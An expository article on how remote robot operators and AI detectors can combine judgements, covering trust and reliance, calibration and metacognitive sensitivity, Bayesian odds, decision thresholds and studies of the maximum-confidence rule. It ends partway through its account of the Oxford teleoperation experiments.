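# Joint human-AI inference in supervised robot missions: when the operator should defer to an AI recommendation and when to override it

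## What the operator and the AI each infer in a supervised robot mission

In a supervised robot mission, a person directs or oversees a robot from a distance and steps in when something goes wrong. Rescue services, fire brigades, armed forces and space agencies all have uses for such missions. For example, a rescue operator might be watching video from a robot inside a collapsed building, with a two-second delay. A detector, software that searches the camera images for people, reports a survivor near the left edge of the frame with 80% confidence. The operator looks at the same spot and sees only rubble.

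When the operator's answer is "rubble" and the detector's is different, one of them is wrong, and nobody can walk over to check. The operator can defer and adopt the detector's answer, or override it and keep to "rubble". Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the US National Academies says this job involves setting goals, watching whether things are going normally, diagnosing problems, and intervening. Diagnosing a problem already requires the operator to judge something they cannot see directly, and an AI may now offer its own judgement.

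Judging whether the shape is a survivor is an inference about how things are, while choosing whether to send in a crew is a decision. An operator who puts the chance of a survivor at 30% should infer "rubble", because that is more likely, but should probably still drive the robot closer, because missing a living person is far worse than wasting ten minutes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make the general point that even a little uncertainty about a catastrophic outcome can be reason enough to choose another option. An operator and a detector can therefore disagree about the shape while both answers lead to the same next step, in which case the disagreement doesn't have to be settled immediately.

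### Why these inferences are hard

Much of the research on people and AI advice uses still images or rows of data. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why robot missions are harder. First, what matters is often a latent variable, a state that the operator cannot observe and has to infer from its effects. A robot that responds slowly to the controls may have a slipping track or a slow radio link, and the video looks much the same either way. Second, the evidence unfolds over time. If a hand moves once in forty seconds, no single frame shows the movement. Third, the operator often has to act to get evidence, for example by driving round a slab to see behind it, or by steering two robots in turn to find out which responds faster.

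The detector analyses only what the operator points the camera at, so a badly chosen viewpoint can impair both the operator's judgement and the detector's. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

Delay and time pressure make these problems worse. With a two-second delay, an operator who turns the camera and sees no change must wait that long to know whether the command failed or the picture is old. Looking at one shape a second time also leaves less time for the next room.

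A second judgement is still worth having because it can rest on different cues. The National Academies committee discusses the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, where responders worked with search dogs and drones. The lesson it draws is that nobody should expect a dog or a drone to search the way a person does. A heat detector, for example, may pick up a body where a person sees only dust.

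### Four ways to divide the work

Designers can divide a judgement between a person and a machine in four main ways.

- The AI advises and the human decides. The detector draws a box round the shape, and the operator confirms or dismisses it.
- The robot asks and the human answers. A robot stops at a doorway and asks whether the floor beyond looks safe to cross.
- Either may take control. The robot's software brakes when the operator steers towards a drop, and the operator seizes the controls when the robot heads into smoke.
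- A fixed rule chooses between two judgements. Operator and detector each give an answer, and a rule that the designers set beforehand picks one, for instance the answer with the higher confidence (the maximum-confidence rule).

AI-assisted inference usually means that the AI makes a recommendation and the operator makes the final judgement. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as the general arrangement in present-day missions. In joint inference, both the operator and the AI make a judgement, and a rule picks or combines their answers. Shared control is also called "mixed-initiative control", and its characteristic problem is that the operator and the AI compete for the controls when they disagree.

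Real systems mix these arrangements. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) recommend that teams write down before a mission when control should pass from robot to person. In one of their examples, a robot must either keep watching a target building or help a civilian get out. They say the robot should ask a human teammate to decide, because they regard value judgements as a human responsibility. If a robot instead asks whether a floor is safe, it is requesting an inference, and a person relying on a delayed picture may have less information than the robot.

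The National Academies committee reports general agreement that the human should be in charge of the team, for both ethical and practical reasons. AI-assisted inference fits this view more easily than joint inference does, because in joint inference the operator gives up the final decision before knowing what the case will be. Humans then keep control only by choosing the rule, and perhaps by being able to suspend it.

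### Trust and reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, at the Catholic University of America and the technology company Honeywell, sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that monitoring lapses or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who still have to run it.

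In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See asked why people misuse or disuse automation. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. A large part of Lee and See's explanation was trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose.

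Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may distrust the detector and follow it anyway because there are three more rooms to search. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, favour measuring the two separately, partly because people can rely on a system without trusting it. Lee and See describe the reverse, an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people followed the advice.

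Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot or AI can do in the current situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which leads to disuse. They add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. An operator who trusts a detector that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right component at the right time. The same robot may navigate well but detect people badly, and its detector may become less reliable in dust.

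Over-reliance means following advice more often than the evidence available at the time warrants, and under-reliance means following it less often than that evidence warrants. Suppose the detector has been right in 95 of its last 100 reports from this building, and the operator has a poor record on blurred shapes. If the operator follows the detector to a heap of bricks, relying on it was still reasonable given those records, despite the bad outcome.

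Many researchers judge reliance by its outcome. In the definition that Raees and Papangelis give, accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, whatever the person could have known. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it with the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person ought to follow that AI, but under the outcome-graded definition they are over-relying whenever they follow it and it is wrong. An outcome-graded figure for over-reliance will therefore include some errors that a sensible operator would also have made. The paper instead proposes strategy-graded reliance, which depends on which party was more likely to be right. This is the better standard for judging an operator, but it is harder to apply. An experimenter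 who knows the true answers can count outcomes directly, but has to argue for what the evidence warranted.

An operator can follow an AI's recommendations at a reasonable rate and still perform badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the person's difficulty in telling cases apart. Suppose a detector labels 100 objects "survivor" or "rubble" and is right about 80 of them, and the operator accepts 80 of its labels. That rate looks about right, but if the 20 rejected labels were all correct, the operator gets 60 right answers, compared with 80 from always following the detector.

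### Calibrated confidence and metacognitive sensitivity

To reject the right twenty answers, an operator needs some sign of which ones are doubtful. The AI's stated confidence is the obvious sign, but it can fail in two ways.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Metacognition is judgement about one's own judgements, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well a judge's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain the difference between calibration and sensitivity and recommend measures that keep the two apart. One such measure, AUROC2, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same judge, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation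 is 1.

Three imaginary detectors show how far the two properties can diverge. Each sorts 100 shapes into survivors and rubble, and each gets 70 right.

| Detector | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on 50 shapes, 50% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 25 of 50 | Yes | 0.74 |
| C | 100% on 70 shapes, 99% on the other 30 | 70 of 70, and 0 of 30 | No | 1 |

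Detector A always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. It has no metacognitive sensitivity, because its confidence is the same on the 30 wrong answers as on the 70 right ones. If the operator has time to re-examine 50 shapes, they have to choose at random and will find 15 of the errors on average. With detector B, the operator can re-examine the shapes marked 50% and find 25 of the 30 errors. Detector C is adapted from an example in Servajean and Servajean. An operator who took its "99%" at face value would be badly misled, but one who had learned what it means would find every error by re-examining 30 shapes.

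Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that engineers can often correct calibration after training by replacing each stated confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, whereas improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. Such a conversion would not help detector A, which reports the same confidence every time.

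Li and Steyvers also show, with a mathematical model and an experiment with 110 people, that sensitivity can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the operator is right on 70% of shapes of every kind, and a rival to detector B in the table is right 75% of the time but always states the same confidence. The operator does best with the rival by always following it, which gives 75 right answers in 100. With detector B, the operator can follow the answers it gives with 90% confidence (45 right) and judge the remaining shapes themselves (35 right), for a total of 80. This advantage disappears if the operator has nothing useful to contribute, because the best policy is then to follow the machine every time.

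AUROC2 tends to rise when the task is easy, so comparing sensitivity between judges takes some care. Fleming and Lau therefore also define metacognitive efficiency, which is a judge's sensitivity relative to what its task performance would allow. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and 0.7 means they lose 30% of it. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models, including GPT-5, on three text-sorting tasks, and all three models scored below 1 on every task.

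Researchers use the word "calibrated" loosely. Nguyen and colleagues classify their AI advisers as well or poorly calibrated by AUROC2, which measures metacognitive sensitivity, so they varied that sensitivity.

### Complementarity

The hope in pairing an operator with an AI is complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either member alone. If the operator alone is right 70 times in 100, the AI alone 80 times and the two together 78 times, the AI has helped the operator, but the team is still less accurate than the AI alone. Nguyen and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that the team be at least as accurate as either member. The National Academies committee expects no advantage over either party alone unless people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its input and control it in time.

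Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those the combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The studies are not about robots, and their results vary so widely that the average predicts little about any one mission. They do show that an AI can improve an operator's work without making the pair better than the AI by itself.

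*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows why combining human and AI answers can add little accuracy. The researchers gave the same questions to people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that stronger ones have since overtaken, and used confidence to choose between the answers. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions and the combination on 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The confidence scores could not identify those questions. Even after calibration, the model's confidence was spread in much the same way over its right and wrong answers, which is a milder form of detector A's problem.

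Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which the model was least confident. Human accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

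## How to settle a disagreement between operator and AI

Suppose a detector gives a 90% probability that a blurred shape is a survivor, while the operator is 70% sure that it is not. If both figures are calibrated and the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the probability that the shape is a survivor can be calculated exactly. In many missions the evidence overlaps, and the same calculation can then be less accurate than either judgement alone.

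### Combining the odds

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The operator's 70% for "no survivor" leaves 30% for "survivor", or odds of 3 to 7. If survivors and rubble are equally common among such shapes, the team can multiply the two odds: 9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7. The probability of a survivor is then 27/34, or about 79%.

Multiplying works because of Bayes' rule, which says that the odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a survivor than if there is none. If a calibrated detector starts from even odds and reaches 9 to 1, its evidence is nine times as probable with a survivor as without one. The operator's evidence has a ratio of 3/7. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among shapes that are survivors and also among shapes that are rubble,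 one judge's evidence doesn't help predict the other's.

With two judges, two possible answers and even starting odds, the combined answer is always the more confident judge's. Here, 9 to 1 for "survivor" outweighs 7 to 3 against. The maximum-confidence rule, tested in the Oxford experiment in the next section, therefore picks the same answer as the full calculation under these conditions. But it doesn't give the combined probability of 79%, and a team that kept the detector's 90% would be overconfident.

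In a real ruin most shapes are rubble, so the starting odds are far from even. The operator's and the AI's stated probabilities each already take those odds into account, so converting both to odds and multiplying them counts the starting odds twice. Dividing the product by the starting odds once corrects this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is only 6.5% after one alarm, but 83.1% after two independent alarms. Combining the two 6.5% figures without the correction would give about 0.5%, and a patient who is probably ill would be sent home.

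### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that missing a survivor is 20 times as bad as searching an empty spot. If the probability of a survivor is p, the expected loss is 20p for skipping the spot and 1 − p for searching it. Searching is better when 20p is larger than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table applies this threshold to every combination of answers the two judges could give at the same levels of confidence, again with even starting odds and independent evidence.

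| Detector's probability of a survivor | Operator's probability | Combined probability | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| 90% | 30% | 79% | Yes |
| 10% | 70% | 21% | Yes |
| 10% | 30% | 4.5% | No |

The crew should search whenever the operator and the detector disagree. Leaving is justified only when they agree on "no survivor", and then only barely. If the detector had output 10% and the operator had given no opinion, the crew should have searched.

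The threshold for searching is higher if crews are scarce and a wasted search leaves another room unsearched. If a miss is only three times as bad as a wasted search, the threshold rises to 25%. The crew should then skip the spot that the detector puts at 10% and the operator at 70%, but still search the one that the detector puts at 90% and the operator at 30%. No detector can determine how much worse a miss is than a wasted search. That is a value judgement, which the people in charge have to make before the mission.

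### Paying for another look

The operator can also drive the robot round the slab for a second view before deciding. Suppose this view shows a person in 95% of the cases where a survivor is present, and wrongly seems to show one in 10% of the cases where nobody is there. A miss is again 20 times as bad as a wasted search. In the disagreement where the combined probability of a survivor is 21%, searching at once has a 79% chance of wasting the crew's effort, so its expected loss is 0.79 wasted searches.

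With the second view, the crew searches only if it shows a person. They miss a survivor about 1% of the time, which adds 0.21 to the expected loss, measured in wasted searches. They waste a search about 8% of the time, which adds 0.08. The total is 0.29, about half a wasted search less than without the second look. If a search takes the crew an hour, the look is worth taking as long as the total loss from taking it, including any harm the wait may do to a survivor, is equivalent to less than half an hour of the crew's time.

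In the opposite disagreement, where the combined probability is 79%, the same look has no value. Even if the second view shows nobody, the probability of a survivor is still 18%, far above the threshold. The crew would search whatever the view showed, so the operator should send them in now. Another look has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. Amin and colleagues similarly define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that the best use of a signal could achieve. This value is never negative, because a person can always ignore the signal, but it does not include any loss caused by waiting for it.

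How closely an operator should check an AI may also depend on its recent mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that errors cluster in the records of software agents. In 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, a model that used the history of earlier errors predicted the timing and type of later ones better than a model without it. They found a similar gain in 950 runs of a second benchmark. In a simulation of supervision with penalties for checking and for each handover, a policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. The supervision was only simulated and the agents were not robots. Still, an operator who has just caught a clear mistake by a detector has some reason to check its next few answers more closely than its long-run record would suggest.

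### Shared cameras and shared errors

Suppose the operator and the detector each give a 70% probability that a video frame shows a survivor. If both estimates are based on the same smear of orange in the frame, the team has only one piece of evidence, and the combined probability is still 70%. Multiplying the odds would count that evidence twice and give 49 to 9, or 84%.

Amin and colleagues model this problem by treating all the available evidence as a pool of small cues. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has, from 0 (all new) to 1 (all redundant). A person who treats overlapping judgements as independent counts the shared cues twice, an error economists call correlation neglect. In the model, AI advice helps even a person who makes this error if the overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person do worse than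 they would alone, and only a stronger AI helps. At high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with AI advice.

In the same model, overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kind of source. A better detector for the same video feed extracts more information, but the operator can also see much of it. A new type of sensor can lower the overlap, so a rescue team may gain more from adding a thermal camera or microphone to the detector's inputs than from a better detector for the shared video.

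Two judgements based on different sensors can still share an error. A warm generator under a jacket, for example, could look like a person on both the thermal image and the video. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how 145 people and five image classifiers sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The correlation between the underlying scores of a person and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. A machine is thus a more independent second judge than another person, but still far from fully independent. The classifiers were older networks, and the errors of current detectors may be more or less like people's.

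### Why no fixed rule is safe

A rule for settling disagreements can fail when the operator's and the AI's judgments are dependent, even if both are perfectly calibrated. In the following 15 trials, the operator and the AI each state a probability that the answer is "yes".

| Trials | Operator | AI | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes in all 9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
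| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes in 2, no in 2 |

The operator gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in ten trials, and the answer is yes in nine of them. The operator gives it 0.4 in another five, and the answer is yes in two. The operator is therefore perfectly calibrated, and the AI's figures are the same. If a probability above 0.5 counts as answering yes and one below 0.5 as answering no, each is right in 12 of the 15 trials.

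A judge who says 0.4 is 60% confident of "no", so under the maximum-confidence rule, the judge who says 0.9 decides both disagreements and is wrong both times. The rule is right on the nine easy trials and two of the last four, for a total of 11, which is fewer than either judge gets alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65 in each disagreement, and multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1 for "yes", so both methods make the same two errors and also get 11.

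Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this weakness is general. They consider rules that combine calibrated probabilities from two or more judges into one definite answer to a yes-or-no question. A rule is reliable if, in every such situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge. A rule is non-collaborative if it always adopts the same judge's answer when every stated probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. (If that judge states exactly 0.5, the rule must always give the same answer.) Their theorem reads: "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative."

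The proof starts from a rule that does not always follow the same judge. The rule must then go against each judge at some set of stated probabilities. For each judge, Peng and colleagues build a situation in which going against that judge is a mistake and no other judge does worse than the rule. Mixing these situations produces a case in which the rule is less accurate than every judge.

The exception is when a judge is certain. A calibrated judge who states a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so a rule can safely adopt that answer whatever the others say. The team could follow the AI by default and let the operator override it only when certain. A stated 0.99 isn't enough, because a calibrated operator is right in 99% of all the cases where they say 0.99, but may be right less often in those where the AI disagrees. The exception is also of limited use because people who say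 they are certain are sometimes wrong, and then they aren't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every situation, but the maximum-confidence rule may still work well in a particular mission. The theorem is only about accuracy, with both kinds of error equally bad, so it does not directly cover decisions in which a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It does show that some common advice to designers is incomplete. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives calibrated confidence and differing errors as two key conditions for a human-machine team to outperform its members. In the 15 trials, both judges are calibrated and each makes one error that the other avoids, yet the maximum-confidence rule still loses.

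### Learning from records

Peng and colleagues say a team can get around the theorem if the judges' evidence is independent, which it can rarely ensure, or if someone learns from past cases how the two sets of judgements are related. In the 15 trials, "no" is always right when the two judges disagree. A team could learn this from a record of 1,500 cases in the same proportions, which would include 200 disagreements. It could then answer "no" in every disagreement and be right in 13 trials out of 15.

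The same record could reverse a decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake. If "yes" means a survivor, survivors were in half of the spots that both judges rated at 0.4 and in none of the disputed spots, where one judge was 90% sure of "yes". A crew with this record should search the spots that both judges rate at 0.4, even though both lean towards "no", and leave the disputed ones.

Each entry in such a record needs the operator's judgement, the AI's judgement and what was really there. The operator has to answer before seeing the AI's judgement, because an answer given afterwards may just repeat it. In learning to defer, a method Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, a program uses records like these to decide whether to answer each new case itself or pass it to a person. Its training rewards the accuracy of the whole system, so the program should keep the cases in which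 the person tends to be weaker. However, the method uses only one of the two judgements in each case and treats the person's habits as fixed.

Steyvers and colleagues combine the person's and the machine's judgements instead. Their model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every possible label, that the true label tends to get a higher score, and that the two judges' scores are correlated. From images with known answers, it estimates how well each judge separates right from wrong labels and how strong the correlation is. For a new image, it finds the label that best explains the person's answer, their stated confidence (low, medium or high) and the machine's probabilities. On the most distorted images, combining only the two answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the machine's probabilities raised this to 70.7%, and adding the person's confidence raised it to 72.2%. Correcting for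 the labels each judge tends to confuse raised it further, to 74.8%.

A person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine had similar accuracy. The weaker the correlation between them, the wider the gap in accuracy could be before they lost this advantage, but even with no correlation there was a limit.

Operators under time pressure may give an answer without a confidence rating. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed methods for that case in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. A confusion matrix is a table of how often a person gives each answer for each true state. Suppose an operator has answered "no survivor" for 90% of empty spots and 30% of spots with a survivor. A new "no survivor" from this operator then has a likelihood ratio of 30 to 90, or 1 to 3, for a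 survivor. If a detector's likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 for a survivor and the starting odds are even, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for a survivor, or 75%. This calculation again assumes that the operator and the detector err independently.

A program can also keep learning during use. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, tested programs that take the features of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI as input, suggest which opinion to trust, and learn from the result. On data from three earlier studies, following the suggestions would have earned 10 to 38% more reward than the decisions people had made. No operator saw the suggestions, so the figures don't account for people ignoring them.

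In rescue missions, the hard part is finding out the outcomes. If crews never dig where the operator and the AI both said "rubble", the survivors they miss there are never recorded, and a "rubble" judgment looks more reliable than it is. Checking a few of these spots at random, at least in exercises, would correct this. The record also goes out of date when the detector gets a new camera or the team gets a new operator.

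### How well people settle disagreements themselves

Most experiments show people the AI's answer and let them decide, rather than using a learned rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an operator does when choosing between "survivor" and "rubble".

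The result depended strongly on who was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast in two of its three tasks, all of which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI by itself. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81%, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but they did not test this in the meta-analysis.

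*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies, all on generative AI. Human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and removing eight outliers among the 54 experiments reduced the gap to 0.20. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the argument about overlap, because they then have less chance to count the same evidence twice.

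In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The study's discouraging average therefore applies to AI-assisted inference and provides little evidence about joint inference.

People may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. With this feedback, the human and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without it, they did 0.17 worse. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Among studies in which the AI also explained its answers, the figures were 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. None of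 the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. An operator in a real mission may wait days to learn what a shape was, or never learn it, and so resembles the participants who got no feedback.

### Judging the policy instead of the outcome

An operator who follows the 79% calculation will send a crew to an empty spot about one time in five. A measure based on outcomes would count each of these errors as over-reliance, even though the operator followed a good policy. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes refined measures that compare a person's answer before and after the advice, including how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. This distinguishes following the AI from already agreeing with it, but it still judges people by facts they did not have when they decided.

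*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, gives researchers a way to calculate the strategy-graded standard. It counts only disagreements, because a person who agrees with the AI from the start isn't relying on it. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the share in which an ideal decision-maker would adopt it, knowing how often each party is right in each kind of case but not the true answer.

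In this example, an operator and a detector disagree 100 times, 60 times in clear air and 40 times in dust. The detector is right in 80% of the disagreements in clear air but only 30% of those in dust, and whenever it is wrong, the operator's first answer is right. Always following the detector gives 60 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows it in clear air and overrides it in dust, which gives 76. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 60%, the share of disagreements that occur in clear air, and the most an operator can gain over always following the detector is 16 right answers. The table shows how three operators, X, Y and Z, would score on average.

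| Operator | Follows in clear air | Follows in dust | Right answers | Wrong advice followed | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 | 26 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 | 24 | 0 | 1.5 |

Reliance loss is what an operator loses by following the detector too often or too rarely, even if they choose the best cases in which to follow it. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the possible gain, which here is 16 right answers. Operator X follows wrong advice 12 times but has neither loss. Operator Y follows the detector too often and loses half of the possible gain.

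Operator Z follows the detector at exactly the right rate but can't tell clear air from dust. A trainer who counted outcomes would see Z's 24 acceptances of wrong advice as over-reliance and might tell Z to trust the detector less, which would make Z perform worse. Until Z learns to recognise dust, the best policy is to follow the detector every time, which would raise the score from 52 to 60.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibrated trust by the reward that a team loses compared with the best possible decision in every case. By that measure, even operator X falls 24 answers short of a perfect score, which would require always knowing which party was right. Their measure needs only the outcomes, so it is easier to calculate than that of Guo and colleagues, which requires knowing how often each party is right in each kind of case. With few cases of each kind, a researcher using the second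 measure can mistake luck for a pattern and set the ideal too high.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to three published experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity. In another, on questions from the American law school admission test, people with AI did better than either alone. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of their loss came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions. In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's straight away, but were slightly worse at picking the cases in which to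 follow it.

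## The Oxford teleoperation experiment: letting the more confident judge decide

The maximum-confidence rule settles every disagreement in favour of the more confident judge, so the operator has no final say. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Robotics Institute and their colleagues tested the rule on people driving simulated robots, pairing them first with each other and then with an AI. The idea comes from earlier experiments in which two people looked at faint patterns on a screen.

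### Why two people can beat the better one

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained the patch. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. In 15 pairs whose members were about equally good at the task, the pair outperformed its better member.

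The researchers explained this with a model in which people share only their confidence. A person's sensitivity, s, is how sharply their answers change as the difference in contrast grows. The model predicts that a pair will have a sensitivity of

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

In the model, a person's confidence is the strength of the signal they saw divided by the noise in their perception. The pair adds their two confidence values, using a plus sign for one display and a minus sign for the other, so the more confident person's choice decides a disagreement. Each value contains one unit of random noise, and the sum of two independent values contains √2 units, so the model divides the sum by √2.

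Two equally sensitive people are therefore 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. But if one has a sensitivity of 10 and the other 3, the pair reaches only 9.2, and the better person should work alone. The pair matches its better member when the weaker one has √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the other's sensitivity. Below that, noise makes the weaker member confident too often for the pair to benefit.

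Bahrami and colleagues checked this by secretly adding noise to one person's display. These unequal pairs did no better than their better member, and most of those below the break-even point did worse. In a further experiment, pairs who could exchange only their answers gained nothing from working together. In another, pairs who could talk still gained, even though they never learned the right answer. This last result is encouraging for robot missions, where an operator may never find out what was behind the slab.

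Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested the rule without letting people confer. Thirty-eight people did the same kind of task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs and took the more confident answer on every item, a method he named "maximum-confidence slating". Those answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised the figure to 71.88%.

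The rule can also make a pair worse than either member. Koriat asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and included items that fool most people. On those items the rule was right only 19.87% of the time, while the better member was right 26.60% of the time and the other member 25.16%. Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that more people would give. The most common answer is usually right, but many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and on that question the more confident of two people is more likely to be wrong. In a collapsed building, a rolled-up carpet that looks like a body to most people would have the same effect, and a detector trained on people's labels might make the same mistake.

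Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, compared the rule with what 29 real pairs decided when they disagreed. The rule beat the better member of a pair only when the weaker one had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity. The pairs' own decisions were no better than the rule's when the weaker member had at least 80% of the better one's sensitivity, but they were better when the gap was wider. Pairs tended to side with the member whose confidence better predicted accuracy, whereas the rule treats both members' ratings as equally reliable.

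### Two people, two robots

*Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford team's study of human pairs, applied the rule to robots instead of still displays. The team recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 80. In each of 100 trials, a participant drove two identical-looking simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each. One robot responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. The participant picked the robot that seemed more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

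The 80 participants worked alone. The researchers then combined them into all 3,160 possible virtual pairs and compared their answers on trials with the same delays. Across these pairs, choosing the more confident member's answer produced a higher success rate than the better member achieved alone. The gain shrank as the difference between the members' success rates grew, and when the difference exceeded 8 percentage points, this rule did worse than the better member.

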